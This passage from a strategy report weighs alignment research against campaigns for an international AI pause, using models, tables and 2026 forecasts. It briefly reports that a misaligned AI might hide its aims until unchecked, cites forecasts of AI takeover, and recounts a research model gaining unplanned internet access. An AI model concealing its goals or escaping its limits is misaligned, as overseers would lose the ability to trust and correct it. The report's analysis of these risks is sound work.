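Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, developers might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before, which could let them catch up rapidly. To prevent this, the plan makes new data centres easy to shut down or destroy. Each country could switch off the other's, or the two could build them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. If the deal failed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

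This would reduce the catch-up problem but could make the agreement more fragile. Friedman worries that governments would be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other critic points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagreed to judge whether somebody had started a dangerous AI project.

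A pause could also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. The 2023 essay cites Germany, whose moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. If regulators require proof that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, developers may be unable to provide it for decades. But biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly quickly.

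These two worries partly offset each other, because a pause can't both collapse and last forever. According to the essay, a pause could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state, since the cost of training AI keeps falling. Someone who finds that convincing should worry more that a pause will collapse than that it will last forever.

The next table combines the failures. The 48% is the authors' estimate, and every other number is invented. The table assumes a 40% existential risk without a pause and counts a permanent ban as an existential catastrophe, since people would never get the benefits of superintelligence.

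| What happens after governments agree to a ten-year pause | Chance | Existential risk | Effect on expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause holds and ends as planned | 45% | 20% | −9.0 points |
| It collapses or is badly weakened, and a faster race follows | 48% | 45% | +2.4 points |
| A careless secret project finishes first | 5% | 60% | +1.0 points |
| It never ends | 2% | 100% | +1.2 points |
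| Total | 100% | 35.6% | −4.4 points |

An agreement that would reduce existential risk by 20 points if it worked perfectly reduces it by only 4.4 on average. If the chance of reaching an agreement is 10%, the expected reduction is 0.44 points, and a campaign that raises that chance by one percentage point adds 0.044 points to the expected reduction.

The result depends most on how much risk remains if the agreement collapses. If five years of research before the collapse left the risk at 30% instead of 45%, the agreement would remove 11.6 points on average, more than twice as much as at 45%. So whether Plan A would help even if governments carried it out badly, as Greenblatt believes, matters at least as much as the chance that they carry it out well. Lifland's 28% risk under Plan A is for an attempt at the plan, so it should already allow for these failures, and subtracting them again would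 count them twice.

### The argument that no rational government would pause

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes the most sweeping case that a pause isn't feasible. It takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but argues that governments can't cooperate as they did over nuclear weapons. Cold War rivals kept their agreements partly because the rivalry would continue, so a country that cheated could expect retaliation. But the first country to build superintelligence might end the rivalry permanently, and it could build it in secret.

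The writer then argues that not knowing the odds is a reason to race, using a rule called minimax regret. The rule is to choose the action whose worst case falls least far short of the best you could have done. The worst case of pausing is permanent subordination to a rival who cheated, which the writer considers much more serious than getting caught and punished, the worst case of cheating.

A commenter objected that the AI might win, in which case the country that built it loses along with everyone else. In Carlsmith's example, counting only extinction, a country that pauses while its rival rushes faces a 60% risk instead of 50%, a regret of 10 points. A country that rushes when its rival would have held back faces a 50% risk instead of 10%, a regret of 40 points. Pausing risks the smaller regret, so the same rule now favors it.

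The rule favours racing again if leaders care enough about who wins. Suppose the value of a shared future is halfway between that of a future your country leads and that of one your rival leads. The rule then favours a pause only if you value the rival's future at least about 65% as much as your own. Below about 11%, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the situation really is a prisoner's dilemma. Soares quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI, which suggests he places a very low value on a future led by China.

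The essay identifies two beliefs that could prevent a pause, though it doesn't show that a pause is impossible. One is that superintelligence would obey whoever built it, and the other is that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. Evidence that AI is hard to control weakens the first belief.

### One company deciding whether to pause alone

A forum writer wanted AI companies that say they must stay in the lead for safety's sake to support this with numbers, and gave an example. In it, a company estimates that it has a 30% chance of successfully using AI to align AI. It also estimates that pausing alone would raise the chance of a global pause by only 3 percentage points, and that there is only a 50% chance that the second-placed company would try to align AI in an acceptable way. The company therefore decides to keep racing. The writer used these figures to illustrate a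 form of argument and didn't endorse them.

They don't yet give an answer, because they leave out how likely a global pause is to lead to success. Suppose it always does, that there is otherwise no chance of a global pause, and that an unacceptable attempt always fails. By staying in front, the company gets a 30% chance of success. By pausing, it gets:

3% × 100% + 97% × 50% × 30% = 17.6%

In the example, racing is much better than pausing alone. To match it, pausing alone would have to raise the chance of a global pause by almost 18 percentage points, six times the figure used there.

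The calculation also assumes that the leading company will certainly make an acceptable attempt, and that the runner-up would be no more likely to succeed if the leader were out of the race. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption (each row keeps the changes above it) | Success if the company races | Success if it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| A global pause always succeeds | 30% | 17.6% |
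| A global pause succeeds 80% of the time | 30% | 17.0% |
| The leader's own attempt has a 60% chance of being acceptable | 18% | 17.0% |
| With less pressure, the runner-up's method works 35% of the time | 18% | 19.4% |

Most of the case for racing came from the company's confidence that it would behave well. A proper estimate would also need to account for how likely a global pause already is, how racing would change that likelihood, how large the company's lead is, and how much its safety research could help others after it dropped out.

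A forum model of a race between the US and China had a similar hidden assumption, that China would keep racing if the US didn't. It put the risk at 10% if the US raced and won, 20% if it raced and lost, and 15% if it didn't race, in which case China always won. With these numbers, racing is safer whenever the US has a better than even chance of winning. A commenter objected that China might also slow down. If that brought the risk below 10%, racing would never be safer.

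### OpenAI's pauses and American politics in 2026

OpenAI showed twice in 2026 that a leading company can stop, at least briefly. In August, it partially halted for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it made a broader halt from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

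This is useful evidence that developers will accept some delay after an alarming incident and can build the means to stop quickly. It is weak evidence about whether a ten-year international pause would succeed, since that would last about 260 times as long as the August halt. OpenAI didn't need a rival's agreement or outside inspectors, and it could restart whenever it chose. The halts were also too short for competitors to gain much, for a secret project to catch up, or for a government to change its mind.

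Brief halts by one company should only slightly raise an estimate of the chance that a long international pause is achievable. Suppose a company would make such halts with 60% probability in a world where the pause was achievable, and 50% in a world where it wasn't. Seeing them would raise a 7% estimate to about 8%. The estimated chance of another brief halt by one company should rise much more.

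Politics has also become more favorable to supporters of restraint, mostly within the US. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although AI doesn't seem to have decided many races.

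President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. In November he said that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation". The elections therefore make hearings and domestic rules more likely but don't help a treaty much, because a president would have to be willing to negotiate it. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic regulation, because a national government already has the power to enforce it.

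### What a researcher or a billion dollars achieves

Research can fail at several points, starting with diminishing returns. It is easy to overlook this and discount only the pause, for its political difficulty.

Lifland's figures implied, as calculated earlier, that each doubling of safety work cuts takeover risk by 8%. At that rate, one more researcher-year lowers the risk by roughly 0.04 percentage points when added to the 200 in the race, and by roughly three millionths of a percentage point when added to the million in Plan A.

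If a researcher-year cost $1 million (an invented figure), the first extra $1 billion would pay for 1,000 researcher-years and cut the risk from 75% to 61%. Under Charles Jones's main assumptions about safety spending, $1 billion would cut the same 75% risk by less than 0.001 percentage points. The two estimated reductions differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

The first estimate is surely too optimistic, because nobody could quickly hire a thousand people as useful as the first 200, and Plan A improves much besides the number of researchers. The second is probably too pessimistic about small budgets, because in Jones's formula the first billion dollars does hardly any more good than the hundredth. Neither is a measurement, and the truth could lie almost anywhere between them, so the tractability of research is at least as uncertain as the odds of a treaty.

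Poor measures of progress are one reason for this uncertainty. Kokotajlo points out that a capable misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so researchers can't simply test for the failures they fear most. The biggest question in the debate, according to *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, is whether anyone can measure and verify alignment progress. Belrose writes that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led theoretical work before GPT-3, has since admitted that its efforts failed.

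One forum commenter asked whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could have produced methods that would have prevented the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If not, the commenter saw almost no hope of aligning superintelligence on the first attempt, with or without a pause. If methods do carry over from one generation of models to the next, both research and extra time are worth much more.

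False confidence can also offset some real progress. Suppose research lowers the risk from 30% to 25%, but developers believe it is now 10% and skip a year of work that would have cut the actual risk by a tenth, to 22.5%. Missing that 2.5-point reduction offsets half of the 5-point gain from the research.

### Faster AI and careless developers

Alignment research can make AI more capable as well as safer. One commenter on the same essay argued that alignment researchers at large AI companies make the world worse because their employers use the results to race harder. The commenter gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example.

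How bad this is depends on how much sooner the research makes superintelligence arrive, since that leaves less time for other safety work. Suppose a discovery lowers the risk from 30% to 28%, and other safety work lowers the remaining risk by 10% a year. The discovery would have to bring superintelligence forward by about eight months to cancel its benefit. A few discoveries might do that, but most alignment research seems unlikely to.

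Developers also have to use what researchers find. Kokotajlo compares safety to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive, and thinks that nobody could build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. Companies in a close race will be reluctant to accept methods that slow them down. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that even under the deal in *AI 2040*, nobody imposes a single alignment plan on every company.

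The careless developers matter most. If three careful companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a takeover and a careless one has a 25% chance, the total risk is 45%. A method that halves the risk from each company that adopts it lowers the total to about 36%, whether the three careful companies adopt it or only the careless one does. Regulation that forces one reluctant company to use an existing method can therefore achieve as much as persuading all the others.

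### Whether a pause is easier than solving everything else

Michael Dickens accepts that the best argument against campaigning for a pause is that a pause may be too hard to achieve, but expects it to be easier than solving, in time and without a pause, every problem that would remain after alignment. Dickens isn't confident that campaigning is the best use of effort, but thinks nothing else looks clearly better.

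The comparison is probably right if there are many separate problems. In the earlier example with eight problems, the chance of solving them all without a pause was 0.4%, well below even the 7% estimate for a near-rational response. But a pause doesn't solve the problems by itself, and a ten-year pause raised that chance only to 10%. If such a pause has a 7% chance of happening, that possibility adds about 0.7 percentage points to the overall chance of solving all eight.

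Research that raised the chance of solving each problem from 50% to 57% would add about as much without a pause. Making that much progress in eight fields that few people work on would be a large achievement, though perhaps not much larger than a treaty between the US and China. The comparison also assumes that solving fewer than all eight problems has no value. If preventing coups would be valuable even while AI welfare remained unsolved, work on single problems looks considerably better, and the difficulty of solving everything is a weaker reason to prefer a pause.

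## How timelines and tractability reverse the ranking

Whether a given sum of money does more good in alignment research or in a campaign for a pause depends largely on how long superintelligence is likely to take and how much each effort achieves. A small model made for this report can illustrate how, though its inputs are guesses.

### A small model

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a risk R of misaligned takeover, and that safety work lowers this risk at a continuous rate k. If nobody intervenes, superintelligence arrives in T years. A funder can use a budget to raise the rate of safety progress by a fraction g for those T years. Or the funder can spend the same budget on a campaign that adds a probability q of a D-year pause, during which safety work continues at rate k. The risk at launch is then:

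- Re^(−kT) if the funder does nothing
- Re^(−k(1+g)T) with the extra research
- Re^(−k(T+D)) if the campaign wins a pause that the world wouldn't otherwise have had

The research lowers the risk by Re^(−kT) × (1 − e^(−kgT)). The campaign lowers it on average by q × Re^(−kT) × (1 − e^(−kD)). The shared factor Re^(−kT) cancels, so research is the better choice when:

1 − exp(−kgT) > q × (1 − exp(−kD))

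If kgT and kD are both small, this becomes gT > qD. Here gT is how many extra years' worth of safety work the money buys, and qD is how many years of pause the campaign adds on average.

The starting risk cancels out of the comparison, so someone who puts it at 4% and someone who puts it at 90% should rank the two policies the same way if they agree on everything else, at least before they account for the downsides of delay.

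This example assumes g = 20%, q = 10%, k = 0.05, a ten-year pause and a starting risk of 40%. If superintelligence is three years away, research lowers the risk by 1.0 percentage points and the campaign lowers it by 1.4. If superintelligence is six years away, research lowers the risk by 1.7 points and the campaign lowers it by 1.2. The next table shows where the ranking changes.

| Rate of safety progress, k | Fall in risk each year | Share of the remaining risk that a ten-year pause removes | Research wins if superintelligence is further away than |
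|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Very little | 5 years |
| 0.05 | 5% | 39% | 4.0 years |
| 0.15 | 14% | 78% | 2.7 years |
| 0.3 | 26% | 95% | 1.7 years |

Fast safety progress favours research because it reduces the benefit of making a pause longer. At k = 0.3, the first five years of a pause remove 78% of the remaining risk, and the next five remove only another 17 percentage points. A campaign with a 10% chance of securing that ten-year pause therefore removes 9.5% of the risk on average, and a longer pause couldn't raise this above 10%. The extra research removes 26% over five years and is still far from any such limit.

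### Halving and doubling the guesses

The values of g and q are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Two methods of estimating what a billion dollars of safety research achieves gave results that differed by a factor of more than 10,000, and published odds for a plan like *AI 2040* range from 3% to 20%. Halving or doubling each input is already enough to change the ranking for most timelines that people now take seriously.

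| Assumptions | Threshold with k near zero | With k = 0.05 | With k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 20%, q = 10% | 5 years | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
| g halved to 10% | 10 years | 8.0 years | 3.3 years |
| g doubled to 40% | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| q halved to 5% | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| q doubled to 20% | 10 years | 8.2 years | 3.5 years |
| g halved and q doubled | 20 years | 16 years | 7.0 years |
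| g doubled and q halved | 1.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |

In each column, the longest threshold is at least 16 times the shortest. Two people could agree that superintelligence is five years away and that k is 0.05, but still reach opposite conclusions fairly confidently because their estimates of both g and q differ from the main case by a factor of two.

The thresholds would be almost the same for a smaller budget, because they depend mainly on the ratio of q to g. A donor with a thousandth of the money might raise the rate of progress by 0.02% and the chance of a pause by 0.01 percentage points. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a ten-year pause would be an extraordinary success for any campaign, so it helps that a donor only has to judge whether the same money would do more to raise the rate of progress or the chance of a pause.

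The model so far counts only misalignment risk. Suppose other AI risks, such as coups and misuse, are as large as the misalignment risk that remains at launch, and that a pause lowers them at the same rate while alignment research does not lower them at all. If the risks are small enough to add together, the campaign removes twice as much risk, which is equivalent to doubling q. With k near zero, the threshold then moves from 5 years to 10. If the other risks fall only half as fast during a pause, perhaps because people waste the time, the threshold is 7.5 years. So someone who worries about dictatorship as much as AI takeover can reasonably prefer the campaign on some timelines where they would fund research if takeover were their only concern.

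Counting the deaths caused by delay has the opposite effect, and it makes the ranking depend on the starting risk again. Suppose k is 0.05, the risk at launch would be 40% without either policy, a failed launch kills everyone, and 0.7% of people die in each year of delay from causes superintelligence would have prevented. A ten-year pause cuts the launch risk by 15.7 points but raises the average person's chance of survival by only 10.6 points. Research is then the better policy if timelines are longer than 2.7 years, instead of 4. If the launch risk without either policy would be 15%, the deaths during the pause slightly outweigh the gain in safety, and research is better on any timeline.

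Both policies also take time to set up. If the funder needs a year to hire and train researchers, every threshold in the table rises by a year, which matters a lot if superintelligence may be only two years away.

### Why short timelines can favour either policy

On a short timeline, faster research has little time to add up. In the model, a 20% faster rate for one year adds only a fifth of a year's work, and a campaign could match that by raising the chance of a ten-year pause by just two percentage points. If the faster rate lasted ten years, the campaign would need to raise that chance by 20 points.

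Some supporters of a pause reason roughly this way. In one forum exchange, a supporter backed technical safety research only cautiously because timelines were short and researchers would probably not solve alignment in time, even with far more money. A critic replied that people should work on alignment because AI companies would probably build superintelligence anyway, since only an international agreement could stop them. The supporter is arguing that gT is small, and the critic that q is small. Both could be right, and the ranking depends on both quantities.

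A short timeline probably also lowers q, because governments have less time to arrange a pause. If q were proportional to the time available and k were near zero, the timeline wouldn't affect the ranking. For example, if the campaign adds two percentage points to q for each year before superintelligence, the condition gT > qD becomes 20% × T > 2% × T × 10. T cancels, so the two policies are tied whether superintelligence is one year away or twenty.

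It might be more realistic to assume that a treaty takes at least two years, so the campaign has no chance before then. Suppose its chance of success then rises by four percentage points a year, up to 20%. With k near zero, research ranks higher if superintelligence is less than four years away, the campaign ranks higher between four and ten years, and research ranks higher again after that. Someone whose timeline falls from twelve years to six and then to three should switch from research to the campaign and back again.

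A shorter timeline could instead raise q by causing alarm. Governments might ignore a danger they expect in 2040 but act quickly on one they expect next year. If so, a shorter timeline would favour the campaign both by raising q and by leaving less time for research to help.

The model also assumes that the funder pays for research every year until superintelligence arrives, so a longer timeline means more money. But if a donor has a fixed sum that pays for 20% more research for five years, it might pay for 50% more over two years, and gT would be 1 in both cases. The timeline would then affect the ranking only through q and through how much returns diminish when the donor spends the money quickly. Returns probably diminish quite a lot, because researchers are hard to find at short notice.

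### What current forecasts predict

Forecast AI timelines have become much shorter in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

A larger change came in November, after the evaluation organisation METR investigated how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If contributions to the speed-up multiply, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*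 that even Kokotajlo's forecast from less than three months earlier, the most aggressive in their group, had given this less than a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Kokotajlo and the other authors of the update now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This replaces Kokotajlo's median of the end of 2028. Other prominent forecasts also refer to the next few years, but they are about different events:

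| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Probably in 2027 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every task |
| Shane Legg | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | "Minimal AGI", an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do |
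| Demis Hassabis | Within two to three years | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities |
| Paul Christiano | "High risk" within three years, and about 10% next year | AI systems take control and people can't stop them |

Legg and Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind. Digg reported Legg's estimate in November 2026, and Kanchwala (2026) reported Hassabis's in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Neither milestone is superintelligence, so using these dates for T would make the timeline too short. Using the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher would also make it too short, though perhaps only by months.

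Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, gave a shorter-term figure of about 10% for the risk of AI takeover next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In a lecture that Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*, he described a takeover as AI systems "call[ing] the shots", with an individual no more able to stop them than to stop the US military. Because he was forecasting a catastrophe rather than a level of capability, his figure fits quite different timelines. It could mean a 20% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to take over and a 50% chance that it then does so, or a 50% chance that it becomes powerful enough and a 20% chance that it then takes over. He also called the field's direction over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming", according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI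 accident is most likely reason you will die*.

Changes as large as those in Kokotajlo's forecast are enough to reverse the model's ranking. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, which was then about 2.4 years away. If superintelligence follows six months later and k is 0.15, close to the rate that Lifland's figures for *AI 2040* imply, the threshold is 2.7 years. Superintelligence is then 2.9 years away, so the research is worth slightly more than the campaign. If the AI researcher instead arrives in September 2027, one of the dates in the November update, superintelligence is about 1.3 years away and the campaign is worth twice as much as the research. But if the shorter timeline also halves q, from 10% to 5%, the two are worth almost exactly the same.

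The November forecast could easily change again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its investigators had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret much of it. Lifland and colleagues relied on this assessment more than on any other source. Their own methods also give dates more than a year apart. Extrapolating from the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, while their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

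That isn't a good reason to assume a long timeline. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Readers who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. By that rule, a company leader's forecast of one year should mean one to three years, which covers the thresholds for k = 0.15 and k = 0.3 in the main case.

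### When AI does the safety research

The model assumes that a year of safety work is equally useful whenever it happens. This is a poor assumption if AI systems are about to do much of the work. The important quantity is then the amount of research done before superintelligence, which calendar time measures poorly.

The METR estimate implies that AI already speeds up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. A new model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.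 If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra thinks AI may currently be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Safety research may not speed up as much. If it too depends equally on labour and computing power, and only labour increases tenfold, its output grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or a little over three. To get the full tenfold increase, a safety team would also need ten times the computing power, which its company would have to take from other uses.

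Deciding what to study is another bottleneck. In the March 2026 note *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Africa thought AI might also roughly double people's productivity at turning vague worries into precise questions within 18 months, and expected judgements about which directions matter to be the last thing AI would automate. As an example with invented shares, suppose technical work takes 60% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, while formulating the problem takes the other 40% and becomes twice as fast. The project then takes 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26 of its original time, which makes it almost four times as fast.

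The available results mostly fit this division. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They scored 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers, after 800 hours of work that cost $18,000. The problem had already been defined and had a numerical score. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. The company also warns that its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These results are from the first half of 2026, and AI has improved quickly since then, so Africa's 18 months may be too long.

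Africa's argument also affects g. Paying people to run experiments may soon achieve very little, because AI can do that work cheaply, while paying the few researchers who are good at choosing problems may achieve more than it used to. Two grants of the same size could therefore have very different values of g.

Calendar time can be a misleading measure of safety research. Suppose superintelligence is three years away, and safety research runs at today's speed in the first year, three times that speed in the second, and ten times in the third. Those three years contain 1 + 3 + 10 = 14 years of work at today's rate, five of them in the last six months. A ten-year pause starting now adds ten years of work at today's rate, because AI stays at its current level, while the same pause just before superintelligence adds 100.

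| With k near zero, g = 20% and q = 10% | Extra work, counted in calendar years | Extra work, counted in years at today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| More research | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Campaign for a pause now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Campaign for a pause just before superintelligence | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Either pause campaign does better than research when measured in calendar time. When measured in work done, the campaign for a late pause is more than three times as good as research, which is almost three times as good as the campaign for an early pause. This order stays the same if bottlenecks limit the speed-up to twofold in the second year and threefold in the third, with figures of 3.0 for the late pause, 1.2 for research and 1.0 for the early pause.

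The late pause loses its advantage if work is productive enough. At k = 0.05 for each year's worth of present-day work, the late pause would remove nearly all the remaining risk, but the campaign for it succeeds only one time in ten. The campaign therefore lowers the remaining risk by 9.9% on average, while research lowers it by 13%.

Research also does well in this example only because the funder keeps adding 20% in the last year, when AI does most of the work. If the money pays for people, and their contribution is negligible next to that of thousands of AI systems, the extra work falls from 2.8 years to at most 0.8, and even the campaign for an early pause does better than research. A funder who expects AI to do the research should therefore plan to secure computing power for the final year, or to persuade companies to set it aside.

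How much safety work happens without a pause also depends on what follows full automation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration requires better AI to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more research even though computing power is fixed, and the research to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second, and he says the outcome "could go either way".

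Suppose AI systems do safety research at ten times today's speed between full automation and superintelligence. If that period lasts three months, it contains 2.5 years' worth of present-day work. If limited computing power slows progress and the period lasts two years, it contains 20 years' worth. Someone who expects three months therefore has a strong reason to want a pause at that point, but a two-year period would provide much of the same benefit without one. Two people who expect automated AI research to arrive on the same date could easily disagree about how long this period will last. Even in the slower case, without a runaway loop, Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times faster, and he thinks the world can't handle that either.

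### Averaging over uncertain inputs

A better way to compare the two policies is to work out the gain from each in every possible case and then average the gains. Most people instead calculate once, using their best guess for each input. This can give the wrong ranking, because the result doesn't change in proportion to every input.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence is two years away and a 40% chance that it is ten years away. The starting risk is 40%, k is 0.05, and the other inputs are as before.

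| Time until superintelligence | Chance | Reduction in risk from research | Reduction in risk from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 years | 40% | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Average | | 1.35 points | 1.24 points |

The most likely timeline is two years, and on that timeline the campaign is twice as good. But averaged over both timelines, research is slightly better, because it achieves much more if superintelligence is far away. Anyone with a short median timeline and a substantial chance of a long one should compare the averages before giving up on research.

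Uncertainty about the rate of safety progress, k, can also reverse the ranking. With superintelligence three years away and k at 0.05, the campaign lowers risk by 1.4 points and research lowers it by 1.0. If there is a 40% chance that k is instead 0.3, the averages are 1.4 points for the campaign and 1.7 for research. Cases in which no amount of work lowers the risk don't affect the ranking, because both policies achieve nothing in them. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is hopeless should therefore rank the two policies by their effects in the other 10% of cases, unless a pause would help in some other way.

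Uncertainty about q is simpler because the gain from the campaign is proportional to q. If q is unrelated to the other inputs, a 10% chance gives the same result as an even split between 0% and 20%. But q probably is related to them, so the next table keeps the average q at 10% and lets it vary with the timeline.

| How q depends on the timeline | q if superintelligence is 2 years away | q if it is 10 years away | Average reduction from the campaign |
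|---|---|---|---|
| Governments need time | 5% | 17.5% | 1.10 points |
| No connection | 10% | 10% | 1.24 points |
| Governments need alarm | 15% | 2.5% | 1.38 points |

Research lowers the risk by 1.35 points in all three cases, so the campaign is better only if a short timeline makes governments more willing to act. Someone who estimated the timeline and the chance of a pause separately could still choose the wrong policy, even if both estimates were exactly right on average.

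Published forecasts seldom give enough detail for this kind of averaging, and the effect isn't always large. In the November update by Lifland and colleagues, one simple extrapolation puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. A two-month difference would rarely change the ranking, but a 40% chance of eight more years can, so a funder needs a forecaster's whole range of dates, including the unlikely late ones.
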